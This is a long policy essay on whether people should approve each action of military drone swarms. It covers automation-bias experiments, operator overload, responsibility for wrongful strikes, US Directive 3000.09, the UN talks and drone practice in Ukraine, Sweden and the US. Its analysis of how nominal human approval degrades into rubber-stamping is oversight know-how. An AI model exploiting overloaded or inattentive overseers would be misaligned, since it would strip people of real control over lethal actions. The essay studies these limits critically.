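| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants changed their decisions about firing at similar rates, in 61.9% and 66.7% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no significant difference. Even when a plain machine displayed its assessment in a text box, participants changed their decisions 65.1% of the time.

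Some of this deference was sensible. The images went by quickly, participants were unsure of their first answers, and those who deferred had been less sure than those who did not. Nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right, so they could hardly learn that the robot's advice was useless. They still used some judgement, since they were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real military targeting, and they recommend repeating the work with trained personnel.

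Participants had unlimited time to think and made one decision at a time. The experiment therefore shows that people can defer heavily to a bad adviser without being overloaded, but not that overload increases deference. It may understate the problem, because participants committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, whereas an approval request shows the machine's answer first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a recommendation. That would lengthen every decision, so an operator could do it for a few requests an hour but not for 40 a minute.

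Experience also affects how much people defer to AI. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on a new swarm might therefore leave operators with just enough knowledge to rely on it too much, though general knowledge of AI is different from experience with one weapon.

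*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study published in November 2025, found more resistance. It compared advice from a robot with advice from a human in ethical military decisions. Participants advised by the robot often questioned its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them described following it blindly. But people who defer to advice may later explain the choice as their own. People are also more likely to dispute a robot's advice on whether to sacrifice one person for several than its advice on whether a dot is a missile, so operators could be sceptical of the first and still routinely accept the second.

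There is less evidence about the effect of workload itself. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, errors rose only modestly as people got busier, but utilisation went no higher than 90%, while the widest approval rule in the valley would require 400%. In the replanning study by Cummings and colleagues, poor results were associated with operators ignoring the software's prompts, not with approving them unread.

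Some overloaded operators concentrate on a few vehicles and leave other requests unanswered, as happened in the strike simulation, rather than approving everything. An operator who reads every request before approving it has real control over at most a quarter of them, while the other drones wait and some serious requests expire. The argument's third premise should therefore be that overloaded operators either approve without judging or fail to answer. The conclusion still follows, because both weaken control over serious actions, and it no longer depends on how strong automation bias is. Which of the two happens probably depends on whether the operator's superiors complain more about mistakes or delays.

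No experiment has yet measured how many deliberately planted wrong proposals operators catch as the rate of approval requests rises step by step. Such an experiment would directly test whether frequent approval gives meaningful control, and it would require only a simulator.

### Routine choices that lead to a lethal one

A defender of wide approval can reply that nobody knows in advance which choices matter. Suppose the swarm is again guarding the convoy with interceptors. It makes three routine changes, none of which needs approval. It moves its only drone with a good camera to the rear to save battery, shifts the interceptors north around the smoke, and spreads the other drones out to search faster. A few minutes later an aircraft approaches from the north. No camera can get close enough to identify it, the nearest interceptor is well placed to fire, and the operator has eight seconds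 to say yes or no. The operator still decides whether to shoot, but can't get a better look first because of the earlier changes.

Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time software asks a person to approve a strike, it may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that constrain the person's choice. They therefore call the standard answer, that no machine should use lethal force without human approval, "as obvious as it is wrong". They also reject approval of every intermediate step, because it would sacrifice the speed and scale that make AI attractive. The two US National Defense University researchers wrote the article for Breaking Defense in a personal capacity.

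Approving each step would not have helped much in the valley, either. The harm came from the combination of three requests, but each looked sensible on its own, and the operator would have approved them all among dozens of others. Hälterlein (2025), in an account of the ideas behind military swarming, quotes the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam, who holds that the collective actions of a complex system are difficult to infer from those of its parts. An operator who reviews actions one at a time would therefore have difficulty noticing their combined effect.

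#### Synthesized Command and Control

Annett and Giordano propose to put the commander's intent into the software beforehand, in a model they call Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. It borrows the idea of a frequency spectrum, as in sound:

1. The system's behaviour is a spectrum, A(*f*). Low frequencies stand for what changes slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits. High frequencies stand for quick reactions to local conditions.
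2. A weighting function, W(*f*), encodes how much influence each part of the spectrum may have, given the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and the conditions.
3. Applying the weighting to the behaviour gives S(*f*), what the system actually does. Slow, stable aims persist, while the weighting strengthens or damps quick reactions according to the context.

The model would also use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so that authority could shift by degrees between people and machines.

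In the valley, the commander could have given a high weight to keeping a camera near anything the swarm might have to shoot. The software would then not have sent the camera drone to the rear, and the operator would have had a real choice later. This addresses the problem of narrowed options better than 40 approval requests a minute would.

The proposal is still a sketch, with no worked example or test. The article also defines S(*f*) in two ways, as the system's actual behaviour in the text and as supervisory constraints in the caption to its diagram. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. Shooting at a delivery drone is a fast reaction to local conditions, but it is the most serious thing the swarm could do all day. The weighting would have to include a separate measure of consequence, and defining that measure is most of the difficulty. A commander who forgets to give the camera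 any weight has the same problem as one who sets poor limits in advance.

Encoding intent can be combined with final approval. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the week before, Annett and Giordano's model also includes mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, transparent outputs, and decision logs that others can audit. They call for deeper human involvement when the risk is high. The checkpoints bring their proposal close to what critics of universal approval recommend.

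The swarm could also request approval when a routine choice would remove an alternative. For example, it would request approval to move the last camera drone, but not to move one of five. Software can count cameras and estimate how many seconds a drone's new position would leave for a decision, but it would miss options that nobody had listed, such as calling the hospital.

### Keeping operators aware

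Small decisions may also keep people alert and in practice. In Ruff's 2002 experiment, people who had to give consent had the best situation awareness. *Human-Swarm Partnerships* (Steane, Oakes and colleagues, 2023), a review of 55 articles, warns that supervisors who only watch a swarm for long periods may drift out of the loop altogether. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) draw on the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz to argue that commanders develop the ability to grasp a situation at a glance through practice, and that deferring to machines erodes it. Their argument is conceptual rather than based on measurements, but the complaint that Patriot crews left before they became proficient is consistent with it.

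The experimental evidence is mixed. Nam, Li and colleagues (2018) had people steer a simulated swarm by hand, watch it steer itself, or share control with it. Trust matched performance more closely among the people who only watched. Nam and colleagues interpret this as better situation awareness at higher levels of automation, and note that it contradicts earlier work. This is indirect evidence of awareness, since trust can match performance for other reasons. Similarly, in the strike simulation, the operators whose computer did the firing gave the best answers about the current situation.

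Taking part in decisions helps awareness only if people think about what they decide. An operator who spends 1.5 seconds on each request would know little about the valley beyond the last request. But the objection is a good reason to keep some routine decisions. An operator who approves only defensive actions has a utilisation of 0.5, so the software could add two route changes a minute, at six seconds each, and keep utilisation at 0.7. It could choose changes that draw the operator's attention to parts of the valley they have not looked at recently, and stop sending them when an attack begins. Most route changes could still go ahead without approval, because the purpose of these requests would be to keep the operator informed.

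### Accepting a slower swarm

Requiring approval for a wide range of actions need not overload operators if the armed force accepts a smaller or slower swarm. A commander who limits each operator to eight drones keeps utilisation within 70% even when every action needs approval. Someone who thinks machines should never act alone near civilians may find this trade-off worthwhile. The argument against universal approval does not refute that position, because it applies only to swarms too large for their operators, and a commander can choose a smaller one.

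This reply has practical limits. However small the swarm is, a person can't approve a manoeuvre in time when two drones are three seconds from colliding, so some collision avoidance has to remain automatic or the drones must fly much further apart. A slower search also harms any people trapped in the smoke. If a convoy's defence is slow, the person harmed may be a driver who had no say in the approval rule.

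The swarm also might not stay small. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a warning by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, that the military advantage of speed may influence what level of human judgement armed forces regard as acceptable. A commander under attack who has fifty drones available is unlikely to launch only eight. If the rule requires approval for every action but doesn't limit the number of requests, the commander can launch all fifty and still comply. The swarm then keeps its speed, but the operator's judgement suffers. A serious requirement for wide approval would therefore also cap the number of drones or the requests per operator.

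### A rule that is easy to check

The best reason to require a person to approve every action is probably that the rule is simple and an inspector can check compliance against a log. A rule that covered only actions with serious consequences would invite argument about what counts as serious, and an armed force that wants fewer delays could keep narrowing the definition. Human approval could then disappear gradually, with a plausible justification for each change.

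But the log would show only that someone pressed a button. The "perfectly obedient" operator in the replanning study, who approved every plan unchanged in less than half a second, would pass the inspection. The rule is easy to check because it doesn't cover whether anyone judged the action, which is hard to check.

A narrower rule can also be simple. Requiring a person to approve every weapon release and every border crossing takes no general theory of which actions are consequential, and an inspector can check a log to see whether the operator was asked. Such a list will miss some cases, such as a detour over an unmapped crowd, so it needs revision after incidents. The inspector could also use the logged number of requests per minute and the time spent on each to identify operators who had no chance to judge the requests, such as one who received 40 a minute.

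An armed force could test operators' judgement directly by planting wrong proposals among the approval requests, much as airport security services insert pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. This would be better done in exercises, because false requests in a real mission would take time from genuine ones and someone would have to guarantee that approving them did nothing. If operators rejected most of the planted errors at five requests a minute and hardly any at 40, the force would know that its approval rule stopped working somewhere between those rates. Such tests are more work than counting button presses, and the planted errors would have to resemble real mistakes closely for the results to mean much.

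### Who is responsible for a wrongful approval

Suppose an operator has been approving 40 requests a minute for an hour, and one of the approved shots destroys an ambulance and kills the people inside. Because the log records the operator's name beside the request, it would be easy to conclude that the operator's carelessness caused the deaths.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Boardman and McNeish connect the term with nominal human control, and write that a person with little or no real agency could not be responsible or accountable for what the system does.

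Blame fell in this way in a civilian case in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been distracted by her phone, so she had more of a choice than an operator with 40 requests a minute. Operators aren't always blamed, however. The American investigation of the Tornado shootdown cleared the Patriot crew of negligence.

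Overload reduces the operator's blame but does not always remove it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because of the earlier, clear-headed decision to drink. They also discuss the pilot of a highly automated aircraft, who should check before the flight, or rely on others to check, that the system will let a pilot do what a pilot ought to do. An operator would share some responsibility for the ambulance if they knew from training that nobody could judge requests at this rate and had a real chance to say so, but kept quiet. An operator whose superiors had ignored the same complaint would have much less responsibility.

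Of the earlier decisions, the commander's assignment of fifty drones to one person matters most, at least if the likely number of requests was known. The designers may be responsible too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that designers must not make it unduly difficult for users to check the system. For a swarm, designers would have to show the expected number of requests per minute before launch and let the operator pause new tasks by reporting overload.

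Article 36 expects investigators to start with the person who assessed and initiated the attack, but to look further if the technology or the information was at fault. Roff and Moyes also want the organisations that produce such systems held accountable, with penalties proportionate to the wrong and the harm. An approval log can help with this if investigators read it as a record of working conditions. For example, a rate of forty requests a minute for an hour reflects the decisions of the people who set up the mission more than those of the operator who approved the requests.

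Sometimes no single person may have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Per-action approval can hide such a gap because there is always a record of who approved each action.

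Moving decisions to an earlier stage doesn't solve this by itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that responsibility becomes harder to assign as control becomes less direct and more people share it, and that a controller who only sets goals can evade it more easily. If a commander's advance limits lead to the destruction of the ambulance, the commander can blame the recognition software, the developers can blame the limits, and the operator can say that nobody asked them to approve the attack. An armed force that replaces most approvals with advance decisions therefore needs to name the person responsible for each limit before the mission, and give that person the time and information to set it well.

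## What governments and armed forces require

Neither American policy nor the text that diplomats have drafted at the United Nations requires a person to approve everything a swarm does. Both cover the use of force and let each armed force decide whether a person must approve detours and avoidance manoeuvres. Governments' written rules on force mostly require only human judgement somewhere in the process, rather than approval of each action or each attack. However, developers describe Ukrainian and American drones whose operators approve each attack.

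### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates.

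CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the policy's 2023 revision, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the Defense Department's policy. This is hard to reconcile with the counter-drone office's 2021 statement that policy required a human in the decision to engage.

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a particular set of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks. Choosing a class of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as selecting a target. An autonomous weapon, once active, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator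 can override it.

An operator can therefore approve shots at one flight of ten attack drones with a single decision, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous. The convoy commander in the earlier example approved shots at a class of targets, any unmanned aircraft that met certain conditions, so the directive would treat the swarm as an autonomous weapon.

For some autonomous weapons, the directive requires approval of the weapon itself. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before it enters service. Here is how the rules would apply to the valley:

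| What the swarm does | Class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drones search and change their routes | Outside the directive | None |
| Drones jam an unmanned aircraft without asking | Autonomous, but non-lethal and non-kinetic | Exempt |
| An operator approves each interceptor shot | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| Interceptors protect the drones from unmanned attackers, and an operator can stop them | Supervised autonomous | Exempt |
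| Interceptors protect a crewed convoy from a mass drone attack, and an operator can stop them | Supervised autonomous | Exempt |
| Drones look for enemy vehicles and attack them without asking | Autonomous | Required twice |

The exemptions cover only the senior review. Legal review, testing and operator training still apply to every armed version.

Before an autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials must check that people have shown they can exercise appropriate judgement using its displays and training. A swarm whose operator approves every shot is exempt from this check, even though its operator has the most requests to judge. Ordinary testing could still reveal an overloaded operator if the testers sent requests at a realistic rate, but the directive sets no limit on how many vehicles or requests one person may handle.

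The rule for supervised weapons has a similar weakness. It requires a design that lets operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In the earlier example, twenty attack drones arrive together and the operator has time to examine only one. Stopping all twenty shots would leave the convoy undefended. The weapon still fits the definition because the operator can veto its shots, even though nobody has examined nineteen of its targets.

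#### When a target group breaks up

The directive also requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. Under this form of plan-level approval, a weapon that can't stay within those limits must break off or get more input from the operator.

Just Security gives an example where it is unclear whether the plan still fits. A brigade sends a swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one.

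At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could be ten kilometres away after 20 minutes, somewhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. The swarm would have to determine whether each tank it found there belonged to the original formation. Asking the operator again would be safer, but a formation of ten tanks would then require ten approvals instead of one. An enemy who knows the rule can increase the operator's workload just by spreading out.

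#### The revision due in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, it orders the Defense Department to update its policy on autonomous weapons and makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. Just Security reports a 90-day deadline for the update, which would have fallen in early September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to American policy.

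### The United Nations text on human control

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 an expert group worked on a draft about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The December 2025 version, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), called on states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One way to do this was to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a system could undertake by itself, as the commander did for the convoy.

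Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists the draft's requirements at the start of the group's last session, in September 2026. Besides limits of this kind, the draft required a responsible chain of command, so that a human could assess whether an attack was lawful. People also had to be able to deactivate the weapon, and only a human could change its targets and "mission parameters".

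If a planned route counts as a mission parameter, the rule requires a person to approve every detour a swarm makes, and the ten route changes a minute in the valley would take up all of the operator's time.

Türkiye rejected this reading on the last day. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said the text allowed autonomous functions within parameters that a human had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation", and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. The chair agreed to put the statement on record, which does not mean that other states accept it. But it is the clearest public statement by any government in these talks that the text does not require per-action approval.

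The chair also explained that whether the text covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. The American directive, by contrast, exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review if nobody intends it to have an autonomous mode. A drone that could attack alone, but whose operator always has to approve the target, might therefore count as semi-autonomous under the directive and still be covered by the Geneva text.

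The two agree more closely about groups of targets. The chair said a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system picks objects within it, the text covers that system.

#### What consensus cost

In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that he removed one whole paragraph to reach agreement. Some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal session that evening, so the public record does not show how states negotiated them.

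The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, the chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the report included a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure that states comply with the law of armed conflict. It is unclear whether "human" in this phrase also applies to "control". Human Rights Watch had asked the group to apply it to both. Austria called the result "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

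### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group's text has no legal force. On 21 November, the review conference in Geneva decided not to start negotiating a treaty based on it. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument. States will decide only after that whether it becomes binding.

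*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the UN talks. At about 2 a.m., the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold clearly wants a treaty, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

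Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. JURIST cites a count of 98 states that support negotiating one or are open to it. The count comes from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, and being open to talks is a weak commitment. A smaller group of 42 states said in a joint statement in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

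Austria's main argument for binding rules is that, without them, each country will interpret the law in its own way. This is a problem with vague phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment", which one armed force could take to mean approval of each attack and another a signature on the day's mission plan.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons and that the weapons can reduce harm in war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. Türkiye joined the consensus in September but opposes using the group's work as a step towards a treaty. At the preparatory meeting, China supported developing rules further and Britain wanted a new mandate with broad support, but neither called for a binding treaty.

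Even a binding treaty based on the September text would probably not change how many approval requests a swarm operator gets, because its rules would apply to targets, limits and the power to switch a weapon off. A treaty could, however, stop a government from setting limits so wide that one decision covers a whole day's fighting, which voluntary norms can't reliably do.

#### The Red Cross position

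The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks for stricter limits than either text. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, it called for limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, so that people can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack. It also called for people to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time. For the September talks, ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and military radars. A bridge or a house, by contrast, becomes a military objective only through its use, location or purpose.

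This comes closer to approval of each attack, although one attack could still include many shots. The ICRC's rules would allow the swarm to shoot down attack drones by itself, but not to select enemy soldiers as targets. The rules would not have protected the hospital's delivery drone, because the software misclassified it as an attack drone.

### What American and Chinese officials said in November

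Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards, according to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks includes that agreement. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

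Even if both leaders accepted Bessent's version, it would require very little, because an operator who answers 40 requests a minute and a commander who only signs the mission plan are both involved in military decisions. The public statements do not specify which decisions need a person or how much time that person should have.

### How Ukrainian units divide the work

Ukraine has more experience of using swarm software in combat than most countries, but much of the public information comes from the companies that sell it. In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, describe software that works out which drone is best placed to continue a mission, given its location, payload and chances of survival. In their account, the software also handles navigation and divides up tasks, while the operator assesses what the drones have found, confirms each target and decides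 whether to attack it.

Fink and Westlake report that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. This is Swarmer's own figure, and it doesn't show how many drones flew together or how often operators rejected a target.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit using Swarmer's software usually flew three drones together and had flown as many as eight. Such a mission took three people, compared with nine without the software. In one attack, the drones reportedly coordinated the exact timing of the strike among themselves. If so, human approval covered the attack as a whole but not its exact timing.

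These swarms are small, and in the valley example eight drones is also the most that one operator could handle if every action needed approval, at a utilisation of 0.64. Ukrainian practice is therefore good evidence that a few people can approve a small swarm's attacks, but weak evidence that this would work with fifty drones. Real combat may also produce far more approval requests than the example assumes.

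#### Approval under jamming

Fink and Westlake also stress that the drones can navigate, exchange information and divide tasks when enemies disrupt communications. Fink and Westlake don't explain how the operator confirms a target if the link is down. The operator would have to decide before losing the link, or the drones would have to wait until it was restored.

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, shows how armed forces can move human approval to an earlier point in an attack. According to Just Security, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal, so the operators could not always change the decision afterwards. Just Security also describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly find, select and hit a target without an operator. That report relies on Ukrainian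 intelligence, which has an interest in how the Russian weapon is portrayed.

### The Swedish test

In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (September 2026) reported on a Swedish drone that went further than the arrangement Fink and Westlake describe. A person drew a map, and the drone used it to pick its own target and bombed it. The person decided where the drone could attack, so this was plan-level approval.

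The American directive would probably classify such a drone as an autonomous weapon, because drawing an area does not select a particular target. The Geneva text would probably cover it too. The drone would meet the demand for a geographical limit, but this alone would not show that the person could foresee what it might find inside the area. One successful strike shows that the technique can work, but it is weak evidence of how the drone would behave where civilians are moving around.

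### American drones that ask before attacking

Some American drones are under closer human control than the directive demands. Anduril's Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", meaning one who can veto its actions. According to Just Security, however, Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when the drone finds a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to attack. This is again a maker's account, and it doesn't show how carefully operators judge each target.

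The consent requirement depends partly on procedure, so an armed force could relax it without building a new drone. The directive prevents some such changes by barring commanders from using a weapon outside the exempt categories without the senior officials' approval. But the exemptions cover both weapons whose every shot an operator approves and weapons that automatically defend other drones under an operator's supervision. An overloaded unit could therefore switch from approving each defensive shot to vetoing mistakes without senior review under the directive, although requirements for testing, training and documentation would still apply.

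The United States is also bringing its military drone operations together under a new command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for establishing the command, Vincent reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The directive does not limit the number of vehicles or requests per operator, but a single command could set a common limit.

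### Workload that the rules leave out

Official rules concentrate on the decision to use force, which is a small part of a drone operator's day. Swedish Defence University's *Open seminar* (2026) summarises twelve in-depth interviews that Olga Matveieva and Vasil Navumau conducted with Ukrainian operators in active combat. Most of the operators' work was maintenance, repair and coordination. They had to keep adapting a changing mix of military, commercial and donated equipment to jamming, damage and shortages. The whole system worked less well when operators were exhausted and became reliable again when they rotated and recovered.

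Twelve interviews can't show how common this is, and the summary includes no measurements of how tiredness affected decisions about targets. It does suggest that a utilisation of 0.64 is too low for a Ukrainian crew, because that figure counts only approvals. If other work took up a quarter of the operator's time during the mission, total utilisation would be 0.89, well above the usual limit of 0.7. To stay within that limit, the operator could handle only 4.5 requests a minute, which in the valley means five drones instead of eight.

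American policy and the UN text leave armed forces to decide how to keep this workload manageable. An understaffed unit under attack will find it easiest to require fewer approvals or spend less time on each. Either practice can comply with a rule that requires only human judgement. An armed force that wants operators to judge each attack would have to set staffing and rest requirements along with its approval rule.
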